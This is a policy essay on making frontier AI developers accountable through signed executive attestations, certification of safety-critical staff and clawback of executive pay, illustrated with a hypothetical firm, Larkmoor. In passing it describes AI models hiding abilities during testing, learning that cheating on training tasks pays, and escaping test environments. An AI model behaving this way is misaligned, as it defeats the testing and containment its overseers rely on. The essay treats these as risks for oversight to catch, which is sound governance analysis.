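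The evidence on reporting quality is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in a 2008 study that companies' use of accounting judgements to flatter their profits rose until 2002 and then fell. But over the same period managers did more "real earnings management", such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Some of the manipulation seems to have shifted to business decisions, where requiring officers to sign the accounts could not catch it. An AI company could similarly avoid bad results by running fewer dangerous-capability tests, without misreporting anything.

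It is also hard to credit the signatures with the improvement, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required audits of internal controls, and the scandals had frightened boards. A cleaner test came in summer 2002, when the Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors hardly reacted to the certifications, while Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their leaders certified. Hirtle attributed this to banks being unusually hard for outsiders to understand. If she is right, a signature may matter more at an AI developer than at a supermarket chain. However, these studies measured what investors believed and could not show whether the accounts were true.

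Convictions for false certification have been rare. The first chief executive to stand trial on the charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion.

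Prosecutors also rarely need section 906, because if they can prove that an officer knew the accounts were false, they can usually charge ordinary fraud as well. Fraud charges are less likely to be available for AI safety, because a false claim to a regulator about model testing may not cheat any investor. An AI attestation could therefore add more to existing law than section 906 did, but prosecutors would still have the problem they had in the Scrushy case of proving what the signer knew.

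### New York's cybersecurity certification

Since 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify each year that they have followed its cybersecurity rules.

The original form let a board or senior officer certify compliance to the best of their knowledge. Since the department tightened the requirement in 2023, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign, by 15 April each year, that the firm "materially complied" during the previous calendar year. They must base this on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which the firm must keep for five years.

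If they cannot sign that, they must sign an acknowledgement that the firm did not materially comply, list the requirements it missed and give a timetable for fixing the failures. This is the best feature of the New York model because it lets an officer report noncompliance honestly. If there were only one form, she would have to lie or refuse to sign without explanation.

In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a broker, agreed to pay $3 million after the department found, among other failings, that the broker had falsely certified compliance. In the best-known cases, however, the companies paid, not the people who signed. The department's 2015 draft of a related rule on money laundering threatened criminal penalties for officers who filed an "incorrect or false" certification, but the final version dropped the threat. The word "incorrect" was a mistake, because it would have exposed officers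 to criminal penalties even if they had checked carefully and got something wrong.

The same department will administer New York's frontier AI law, and it already has a form, a filing system and experience checking certifications against records.

### How the signature disappeared from state bills

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closest to applying this idea to AI. Early versions required developers of the largest models to send a new state body a yearly certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

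Critics in the start-up world claimed that founders could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, which was broadly right. But Californian law also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one she knows to be false. A chief technology officer who certified compliance without qualification and without checking would therefore have faced more legal risk than Wiener's answer suggested. An honest belief that the company complied would still have protected her, and it seems reasonable to expect her to have grounds for that belief.

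In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the perjury provision, and his office announced that the bill no longer contained any criminal penalties. The bill still required the officer to sign a yearly statement, now to the attorney general, and to describe how she had checked compliance, including what she had read, what testing supported the statement and which third parties she had relied on. This was better drafting than the perjury clause, because an officer can easily sign a bare certification but would struggle to describe a review that did not happen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size without regard to how risky their uses were.

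Judging by their main requirements, none of the three state laws that followed brought back the signature requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance but did not require those people to sign anything. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed requires a filing on owners and contacts, which the company must renew every two years or when the information changes. As Gluck notes, a missing or false filing costs the company $1,000 a day.

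California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban has nearly the same legal effect as an attestation, but it applies to the company rather than an individual officer, and the company can often avoid the subject by making no specific claim.

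Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they follow their own policies. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts see this as a step towards greater accountability. The comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the audits, a disclosure filing like New York's and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but no signature by a company officer.

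### What federal lawmakers would have auditors sign

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months to check whether they complied with the law and whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier's lead partner would have signed to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material.

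Obernolte and his co-sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to have a yearly audit, signed by the lead auditor, of whether they follow their own frameworks. Large developers are those that over three years have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also need an assessment at least every six months, signed by the verifier's lead partner, of whether their precautions are good enough.

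No company officer signs either report. The yearly audit must assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its framework, but the bill does not make those people answerable. The developer's own written response to each six-monthly assessment, which it sends to the government, needs no signature either. A material misrepresentation in that response could cost the company up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, far more than a state could collect for a single violation. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation at one per day.

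The bill's ban on knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany new models is also narrower than the June draft's. The draft's ban expressly covered claims about compliance with the developer's framework, while the bill's covers only the subjects that the reports must address, such as risk assessments and their results.

Apart from general criminal law, individuals risk prison only if they wilfully violate an emergency order to stop or restrict a model, or direct someone else to. They could face up to 10 years and a $1 million fine. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime under general law, with a maximum of five years in prison, so an executive who knowingly sent the Commerce Department a false report could be prosecuted even without a signature. The signature would make it easier to prove who was responsible for the lie.

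Replacing the officer's signature with an auditor's is a loss, because the chief executive may know what the developer kept from the auditor. Listed companies need both an auditor's opinion and officers' certifications, which are partly meant to stop officers from misleading the auditor. The federal bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. The shield may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the work, but it means that neither the chief executive nor the verifier, the people best placed to notice a false report, would have much to lose personally from an honest failure to look.

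The bill might also stop states from adding a signing requirement of their own. It would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and a rule that made a chief executive sign for compliance with a safety framework would probably count as one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the clause's targets.

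The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al. 2026) described the shape of any AI legislation as still unclear. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

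### What each text requires

| Law, bill or pledge | Who signs | What and how often | Penalty for the company | Penalty for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early versions | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Certification of compliance, yearly | Up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | Prosecution for perjury |
| SB 1047 as vetoed | The same | Statement of compliance and how the officer checked it, yearly | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | No criminal penalty in the bill |
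| RAISE Act as passed | Nobody; the company designates senior personnel | No attestation | Up to $10 million; $30 million for later violations | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Nobody attests | Filing on owners and contacts, every two years | Up to $1 million; $3 million for later violations | None |
| SB 53 | Nobody | No attestation | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| SB 315 | No company officer, on the Future of Privacy Forum's account | Independent audit; filing on owners and business details | Up to $3 million for later violations | None that the Forum describes |
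| June 2026 federal draft | Verifier's lead partner | Audit and assessment, every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None for failing to attest |
| FRONTIER Act | Lead auditor; verifier's lead partner | Audit yearly; assessment at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Up to 10 years in prison, only for wilfully breaching an emergency order |
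| White House accord | Company leaders | A pledge, signed once | None | None |

The accord is the only current text in the table that top executives of AI companies have signed. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (September 2026).

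The executives who signed the accord promised future action, whereas someone who signs an attestation vouches for what has already been done. A broken promise counts as a false statement only if the person never meant to keep it, which is very hard to prove. Consumer protection law might reach a company that publicly claims to keep the accord while ignoring it, but the case would again be against the company, not the executives. The signatories could make the accord much stronger without new legislation if each published a signed yearly account of which commitments their company had met.

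The quickest way to make a signature compulsory in the United States is probably through New York. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act gives the state's regulators direct power to make rules. The Department of Financial Services could try to add a certification to its filings, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. Developers might argue in court that the legislature deliberately left out a certification requirement, and the FRONTIER Act, if passed, would probably override it.

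### What the words commit the signer to

Small differences in wording decide whether an attestation catches anybody.

| Wording | What makes it false | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The company complied" | Any departure, however trivial | No officer of a large company can know this |
| "The company complied in all material respects" | A departure that matters | Somebody has to define what matters |
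| "To my knowledge, the company complied" | A departure the signer knew about | Rewards her for not asking |
| "To my knowledge after inquiry, the company complied" | A departure she knew about, or no real inquiry | The authority must decide how much inquiry is enough |
| "The company materially complied, as our records demonstrate" | Records that do not support the claim | A company with tidy files and poor judgement can pass |

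An unqualified statement that the company "complied" looks like the strictest wording but may work worst. A frontier developer's framework can contain hundreds of commitments, and one late review would make the statement false. If every signer is technically guilty, the authority will ignore most breaches, and officers will learn that they need not take the statement literally.

The phrase "in all material respects" works in accounting because auditors have decades of practice in judging what would matter to an investor. No similar practice exists for AI, so the rule has to define "material". A departure from the framework could count as material if it might have changed a decision to train, use or release a model, or if it meant that a safeguard the framework relies on was not working.

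If the statement officers sign includes the words "after inquiry", ignorance is no longer a defence and may itself be a breach. The test for reasonable steps can be used to decide how much inquiry is enough.

### How attestations fail

A chief executive cannot check everything herself, so companies build chains of sub-certification. Each division head signs a statement for the chief executive, each team leader signs one for the division head, and so on. The forms can do some good, because an engineer's refusal to sign is a warning that is hard to miss. But they also let everyone above her rely on a piece of paper. If 30 people at Larkmoor sign, and each has a 2% chance of overlooking a material departure in their own area, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Each form strengthens the chief executive's legal position but may not make her own statement any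 more reliable. Carlos Abarca's letter from SABIS was a smaller example of the same problem.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with. American courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids a fact as if she knew it, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that she must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who never set up a way for testers' doubts to reach her may fall outside that rule. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses this by requiring executives to certify that a reporting system exists and that they have checked it works, and an AI rule should do the same.

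The third failure is the most likely one in AI, because the developer writes the rules it signs for. If the rule is "Larkmoor will conduct appropriate testing before deployment", nobody could prove that a signature under it was false. A checkable version would be "Larkmoor will not release a model until people who did not train it have tested it on at least 500 new scenarios". Under SB 53, companies design their own risk practices, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail in their frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. The CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in state bills on publishing and implementing such frameworks, so the same weakness is likely to spread.

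An attestation would give the lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises. Two remedies seem promising. The authority can set a minimum for what a framework must contain, as the FRONTIER Act would require within 180 days of becoming law. The officer can also sign for facts as well as compliance, including which models the company tested, on what dates, and which tests it skipped, since these are hard to state vaguely.

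### A draft for a frontier developer

Larkmoor's chief executive might sign this every six months, and again before any major release:

> I am the chief executive of Larkmoor. This statement covers 1 January to 30 June. After the inquiry described in Annex A, I believe that Larkmoor complied in all material respects with its published safety framework, except as listed in Annex B. A departure is material if it could have changed a decision to train, use or release a model, or if it disabled a safeguard. Annex C lists every model above the framework's size threshold that Larkmoor trained or used internally, the dangerous-capability tests it ran on each, the results, and any required test it did not run. Test results, reported faults and objections from safety staff reach me unedited by the managers they concern. I checked this during the period as described in Annex A. I know of nothing else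 that would lead a well-informed reader to doubt this statement. The safety lead has read this statement, and her comments are attached in full.

Annex A borrows from the vetoed version of SB 1047. It would list the documents the chief executive read and the people she questioned, including some who do not report to a division head who signed a form. Annex B serves the same purpose as New York's acknowledgement of non-compliance. In the example of the untested model, the three weeks would appear in both Annex B and Annex C, so hiding them would require false statements in both.

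The safety lead comments on the certification but does not certify, because she controls neither the training runs nor the releases. Her comments still make it risky for the certifying officer to omit something she knows about, and attaching them is no burden if she agrees.

Penalties should depend on the signer's fault. A signer who knows the statement is false should be prosecuted, and the authority should fine or ban one who signs without a real inquiry. An honest mistake after proper inquiry should carry no penalty. The AI Agent Accountability Act would punish developers for inadequate safeguards against hacking, so an attestation law could leave such failures to other rules.

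The authority should fine a company much less for a departure that it disclosed and fixed than for one that it hid. If every departure listed in Annex B brought the maximum fine, the chief executive would have a strong reason to list none and hope that nobody found out. Lower fines would let some careless companies off lightly. A company that listed the same departure three times in a row would have shown that it did not intend to fix it, and it should no longer qualify for the lower fine.

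## Certifying technical staff as fit for safety-critical work

Larkmoor's chief executive depends on the people who ran the tests, so she can question her staff carefully and still sign a statement that is wrong. UK financial firms must vet staff below the named managers if those staff could do serious harm. In some other industries, the state examines such staff itself.

### How UK firms certify staff

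Certified staff include traders, mortgage advisers and the managers who supervise them. Katten reports that the rules cover about 139,000 people in 261,000 roles. Under the FCA's rulebook, certified staff also include those who approve a trading algorithm for use or monitor whether it still complies with the rules. UK firms therefore already certify people to make decisions about software that acts by itself.

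To decide whether someone is fit and proper, a firm assesses their honesty, competence and financial soundness. Honesty covers matters such as convictions, dismissals and past dealings with regulators, while competence covers training and experience. Financial soundness covers bankruptcy and unpaid court debts, presumably because someone in serious money trouble is easier to tempt. Having little money does not count against anyone.

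A bank that wants to hire a trader asks her employers from the past six years for references, which must disclose any disciplinary action for breaking the conduct rules. The FCA now expects employers to reply within four weeks, down from six. If the bank then judges her fit and proper, it issues a certificate, and it repeats the assessment every year.

A trader under investigation could try to avoid a bad reference by resigning before the investigation ends. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) adds guidance on when a firm should tell the next employer about suspected misconduct in such cases. Some respondents objected that this could spread unproven allegations.

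Certified staff must also follow the conduct rules, which require integrity, due skill and care, and openness with regulators. The firm must tell the regulator when it formally disciplines someone for a breach.

Firms complained to the FCA about having to check criminal records every year, but no rule requires this. Since April 2026 the FCA has made clear that firms can email certificates and make the fitness assessment part of annual appraisals. The PRA has no set expectations about the form of the assessment, according to KPMG (2026).

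### Why the government wants certification out of the statute

The yearly certification requirement comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, so the regulators cannot drop it themselves. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the government plans to repeal sections 63E and 63F, which impose it.

Most of the 58 respondents to the government's consultation supported this. Large firms described doing thousands of individual assessments a year, which took up the time of personnel staff, compliance staff and line managers. HM Treasury reports that several called the certificate a formality that offered little assurance beyond the firm's own records. Firms also complained that the rules applied to junior staff and overlapped with other requirements, such as those on training.

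A small minority replied that certification reinforces accountability below the senior managers and standards might diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms. Some respondents suggested keeping the regime but dropping the certificate or the fixed yearly review, though most supporters of reform thought such changes would save too little.

The expected saving of £133 million a year is a little under £1,000 per certified person, which may be a reasonable amount to spend on checking someone who could ruin a customer. But HM Treasury's summary gives no example of a yearly check that exposed an unfit employee, and defenders of the checks would have had good reason to mention one.

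In April 2026 the government still expected the regulators to consider a replacement, but in October the FCA proposed having none. Firms would rely on existing rules, which require them to check people's honesty and competence when appointing them and whenever there is reason to, according to National Law Review. The PRA would keep a requirement that banks and insurers take reasonable steps to fill the affected roles only with people of good repute and integrity. The FCA has also suggested a new name, the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime", according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026). The bill that would make the change possible was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

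Under these proposals, firms would no longer have to obtain regulatory references for the staff they used to certify. This is probably the most serious loss, because a bank can judge a trader's skill for itself but needs her last employer to tell it why she left.

### A licence from the state

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who operate commercial reactors. Under its long-standing rules, a new operator goes through these steps:

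1. The power company trains her, usually for well over a year, and certifies that she has finished the programme and needs a licence.
2. A doctor examines her, and the company certifies that her health is unlikely to cause dangerous errors.
3. She takes a written examination on reactor theory, the plant's systems and its emergency procedures.
4. Examiners watch her work with a crew on a simulator of the control room while they introduce faults, such as a pump failure. They also question her on how to operate the plant's equipment.
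5. If she passes, she receives a licence for that plant, which lasts six years. It ends sooner if she leaves the company.
6. To keep it, she has a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. If she works too few shifts in a quarter, she must spend time under supervision before she can return to the controls.

A trainee may operate the controls only under a licensed operator's supervision. The Commission can suspend or revoke a licence.

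The biggest difference from UK certification is that operators must demonstrate their skill to someone other than their employer. The state still relies heavily on the company, which provides the training and often drafts the examination for the Commission's approval.

A licence does not guarantee that its holder is fit for safety-critical work. The operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 were licensed, but the presidential commission that investigated found their training badly deficient. The examinations they had passed did not prepare them for the accident. Regulators have since put much more weight on simulators.

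### Which AI jobs would count

At Larkmoor, perhaps 30 people out of 600 do work in which one person's mistake could defeat a safeguard. Most researchers would need no certificate. Four jobs stand out:

| Job | Mistake that matters | Practical examination |
|---|---|---|
| Running dangerous-capability tests | Reporting that a model lacks an ability it has | Find a skill that the examiners have trained a model to hide; explain what 300 clean results do and do not rule out |
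| Building containment for AI agents | Leaving a route to outside systems | Find faults planted in a test environment; stop a running test within a set time |
| Controlling access to model weights | Letting in someone who steals or leaks them | Handle a series of requests, including an urgent one from an executive that breaks the rules; trace a simulated leak through the logs |
| Approving training environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises) | Letting a model learn that cheating pays | Pick out the environments in which a model could score well without doing the task |

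Checks on honesty and finances matter most for staff who control access to model weights, because a thief might bribe them. They matter less for staff who review training environments, because the more likely problem there is a lack of skill.

Researchers have built models that could be used in the first examination. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. An examiner should therefore give candidates the same access they will have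 at work. A certificate would mean little if Larkmoor then gave its testers less access than they had in the examination.

Existing credentials are mostly for auditors and compliance staff. ISACA, a professional association, offers an Advanced in AI Audit qualification to people who already hold certain audit qualifications, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance. Both use multiple-choice exams, so holders have not had to show that they can draw out a model's hidden abilities.

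The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with technical work. It calls for qualified evaluation teams and gives examples of suitable experience, including a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. These are reasonable hiring criteria, but meeting them is weak evidence that someone can run a particular test well. The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards making AI assurance a profession. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would license organisations that assess developers, but not the individuals who work for those organisations.

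Under the most workable design for now, the developer would issue the certificate after an outside examiner had set and marked the practical test, and developers would have to exchange references. A full state licence would require an authority to employ examiners who know the work better than the candidates, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies. The certificate should lapse when the work changes substantially, for example when Larkmoor starts testing groups of agents that can communicate with each other. A fixed yearly renewal would repeat the part of the UK regime that firms found least useful.

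### Objections

Nuclear examiners can draw on an agreed catalogue of what an operator must know. No equivalent exists for AI, and a containment examination written in 2024 would probably have omitted the possibility of hundreds of agents joining an attack. The lack of such a catalogue is the most serious objection to certification. Testing candidates with planted faults partly answers it, because an examiner who has hidden a leak knows that it is there, whatever experts think about containment in general. But planted faults test only for problems that somebody has already imagined, so a certificate would be good evidence of a tester's basic competence but weak evidence that she would notice a new kind of fault.

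Certification would be evidence of a tester's competence, not of the quality of any particular test, so a chief executive would still have to read the test results before approving a release.

Certification should cover only control over dangerous work, since researchers may fear that it will slow them down or let an authority decide which methods are respectable. A researcher would need a certificate to connect an unreleased model to a network, but not to publish a paper on a new way to test models. Uncertified staff could do the dangerous work under supervision, as trainee reactor operators do. An independent body should examine outside testers, because a developer that certified them could exclude those who found the most problems.

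Employers could also use the power to certify to silence dissent. If certification had applied when OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust, the company would have had to consider whether to tell their next employers that it doubted their integrity. The field has so few employers that one bad reference could end a researcher's career.

Section 63F of the UK statute gives staff a little protection by requiring a firm that refuses a certificate to give the person written reasons for any action it plans to take as a result. An AI regime would need more. Staff should be able to see their references and attach a reply, and to appeal to the authority if they lose a certificate within a year of raising a safety concern. The authority, not the employer, should decide whether speaking to a regulator or an outside evaluator counts as misconduct. A state licence would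 add only limited protection, because a reactor operator's licence also ends when her employer dismisses her.

The cost to small firms depends mainly on whom the rules cover. Even if certification cost ten times as much per person as in UK finance, Larkmoor would pay about £300,000 a year for its 30 people, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Start-ups that adapt somebody else's model should be exempt. Small companies that train frontier models themselves should not be, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. A shared examining body could spare them the expense of designing tests. The shortage of certified staff may hurt them more than the fees, since larger rivals can hire away the few people who pass.

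### When AI agents do the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude at a level it labels AL4, where people supervise. The figure is uncertain because the company used its own models to make the ratings. It also covers all research and development, so the share for containment or dangerous-capability testing could be much higher or lower. But if an agent builds Larkmoor's test environments, certifying the engineer who used to build them achieves little.

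Certifying the agent makes only limited sense. Larkmoor should test whether it finds planted faults, but an agent has no career to lose and no former employer to ask about it, and its abilities may change whenever the company updates the model or gives it new tools. Copies of the same model may also share an undetected weakness, which could affect every environment they build.

The UK's treatment of trading algorithms suggests certifying both the person who approves the agent for a task and the person who monitors it. The approver would need to know which permissions the agent needs and what testing supports its use. The monitor would need to recognise the agent's mistakes and be able to stop it. Both could take a version of the examination in the table, reviewing an agent's work that contains planted errors.

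A monitor's workload would matter as much as her skill. Suppose Larkmoor's agents make 400 changes a day to its test environments, and a proper review takes ten minutes. One monitor working eight hours straight could check 48 of them, or 12%. Her certificate should therefore state how much work she may supervise and which changes need her approval before they take effect. If the company exceeded that limit, the named manager who set her workload would be at fault.

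Nuclear regulators have considered lighter rules where safety depends less on people. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that operators of some new reactors, designed to stay safe in an accident without human action, could work under a general licence instead of individual licences from the Commission. AI developers may one day make a similar case for their agents, but they would first have to show that the agents' work stays safe when nobody is checking it. For now, the July attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that claim.

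## Putting executives' pay at risk

Certification can keep an incompetent engineer away from a test environment, but it doesn't change the incentives of a competent executive who is rewarded for launching before a rival. The damage may come to light three years after the launch. Before 2008, bank staff similarly collected bonuses on deals that looked profitable and kept the money when the deals went bad.

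Regulators responded with deferral, which means paying part of a reward years later. A company can then cancel the unpaid part, which bankers call malus. Recovering money already paid is called clawback.

### A $20 million award

Suppose Larkmoor awards its chief technology officer $20 million for a year in which one of its models got out of a test environment. She knew about the escape and told her staff to keep quiet. Larkmoor pays 40% of the award ($8 million) at once and defers the other 60% ($12 million), which vests, or becomes hers, in five yearly parts of $2.4 million. How much the company can take back depends on when somebody finds out:

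| Deferred parts already vested | Malus can cancel | Clawback must pursue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0 million | $8.0 million |
| One | $9.6 million | $10.4 million |
| Two | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Three | $4.8 million | $15.2 million |
| Four | $2.4 million | $17.6 million |
| Five | Nothing | $20.0 million |

Malus is much easier than clawback. If an engineer reveals the escape after two parts have vested, Larkmoor can cancel the remaining $7.2 million by not paying it. To recover the other $12.8 million, it has to ask the executive to return the money and perhaps sue her. If she paid half of that in tax, she has at most $6.4 million of it left, and she may have spent some of that on a house.

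If the award is in shares, Larkmoor should set the amount to cancel as a number of shares, not a sum of money. If the share price tripled in those two years, the unvested part would be worth $21.6 million, and cancelling only $7.2 million of it would leave her with $14.4 million.

### What UK banks must do

The *Remuneration* part of the PRA's rulebook covers staff whose work can materially affect a bank's risks, including its directors. A bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a large bonus and 60% of the rest, for at least four years. It must pay at least half of the whole bonus in shares or similar instruments. Small banks are exempt from its rules on deferral, malus and clawback.

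A bank should cancel deferred pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, if the finances of the bank or the person's unit deteriorate badly, or if risk management materially fails. Clawback has the same triggers except financial deterioration, and applies for seven years from the award. The bank can extend this to ten years for a senior manager if an investigation has begun.

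Under the Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025), which explains how the PRA expects banks to apply the rules, banks should also consider cutting the pay of people who could reasonably have been expected to know about a failure but did not deal with it or report it. The same applies to senior people who were only indirectly responsible, and the failure need not have lost any money. Under this guidance, the executive who read "network issues" before the payroll break-in and asked no questions would probably lose pay, even though she hid nothing.

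Two of the PRA's other rules would matter even more at AI developers. Staff must promise not to hedge or insure their deferred pay, since an executive who had passed the risk to someone else would no longer care about it. And when a banker changes jobs and the new employer replaces the deferred pay they lost, the old bank can still notify the new one to reduce it. AI companies compete so hard for senior people that, without such a rule, an executive could escape malus by changing jobs.

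The PRA and the FCA loosened the regime in October 2025, as the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out. Some senior managers previously had to wait seven years to receive all of their deferred pay, with nothing vesting until the third year. The regulators first proposed cutting this to five years, then settled on four, with vesting from the start. A senior manager with a £1 million bonus used to have £600,000 deferred, and at least £468,000 must now be deferred.

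The regulators wanted to help banks attract staff and to match practice abroad. They also had data on how long bad decisions take to surface. In recent years, banks discovered 70% of the adverse outcomes within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. That means nearly a third of failures surface after the last deferred payment has probably gone out, and many of the others surface when little is left to cancel. The PRA points out that clawback still runs for seven years, but more of the money would now have to be recovered after it is paid, which is harder than cancelling it beforehand.

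The AI incidents reported in 2026 came to light much faster. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins within about four months, so a four-year period would have been ample. A stolen copy of a model's weights, or a flaw that a model hides during testing, could take much longer to notice, so a developer should probably not copy the shorter UK period until comparable data exist for AI.

### What American companies must do

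Since 2 October 2023, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required listed companies to have a clawback policy, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation*. The policy applies when a company has to correct its published accounts. If an executive received $5 million for hitting a profit target but would have received $3 million under the corrected accounts, the company must recover $2 million.

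| | UK banks | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whose pay | Staff who can materially affect the bank's risks | Current and former executive officers |
| Trigger for recovery | Misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management | A required correction of the accounts |
| Does responsibility matter? | Yes, the bank weighs how close the person was to the failure | No |
| How far back | Seven years, sometimes ten | The three financial years before the correction was required |
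| Pay covered | Bonuses of every kind | Only the excess, and only in pay that depended on financial results |

The American rule ignores fault because its purpose is to return money that the executive should never have received. Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the Securities and Exchange Commission accepting that companies will recover pay from officers who had no direct role in the error. Ignoring fault makes the rule simple to apply, since nobody has to judge what a competent person would have done. But the rule would not apply to the hidden escape at Larkmoor unless the escape also made the accounts wrong, for example because Larkmoor had left out a large liability to a victim.

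Companies can go further voluntarily, as Wells Fargo did. To meet sales targets, its staff had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016, after the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, the board cancelled $41 million of unvested shares held by John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. The following April it cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options and recovered a further $28 million that the bank had already paid Stumpf.

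The total was about $135 million, one of the largest recoveries from bank executives. Only the last $28 million was clawback, which suggests that a company can recover much more pay while it still holds the shares. However, the board took no action on the executives' pay until after the penalties had made the scandal national news, even though the *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure in December 2013.

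### Does it make anyone more careful?

The best real-world evidence comes from the UK's 2010 pay code for banks. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared banks with other British companies before and after the change. Both groups contributed more to systemic risk, the danger of failures spreading through the whole financial system, but the increase was smaller at banks, as regulators had hoped. However, banks were also adapting to tougher capital rules, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of those rules from those of the pay code. More chief executives also left UK banks without being forced out.

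Investors seem to have approved of the code. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?*, an earlier version of the study found that affected firms' shares rose 5% in the three days around the code's announcement.

Experiments can isolate the effect of malus, though the participants are volunteers playing for small sums. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) found that people took more risk when their bonus rose with gains but did not fall with losses, and that malus reduced this risk-taking. This effect weakened or disappeared when the bonus depended on reaching a high target.

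In a later experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 253 participants made investment decisions. Malus again reduced risk-taking when people's bonuses depended on their own results, but it worked much less well when bonuses depended on beating their peers. This matters for AI because the value of an executive's shares depends heavily on whether her company stays ahead of two or three rivals. Participants took less risk when nobody on a team could get a bonus unless the team avoided a loss, which is an argument for putting several executives' pay at risk together.

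Deferral can also raise pay, because staff want more money if they have to wait for it. *Does the bonus cap work?*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog written by Bank of England staff, reports a study of six large UK banks that found some evidence that deferral rules raised total pay. The same study found that a separate limit on bonuses, which the UK has since abolished, had moved pay into salaries, which malus cannot reduce.

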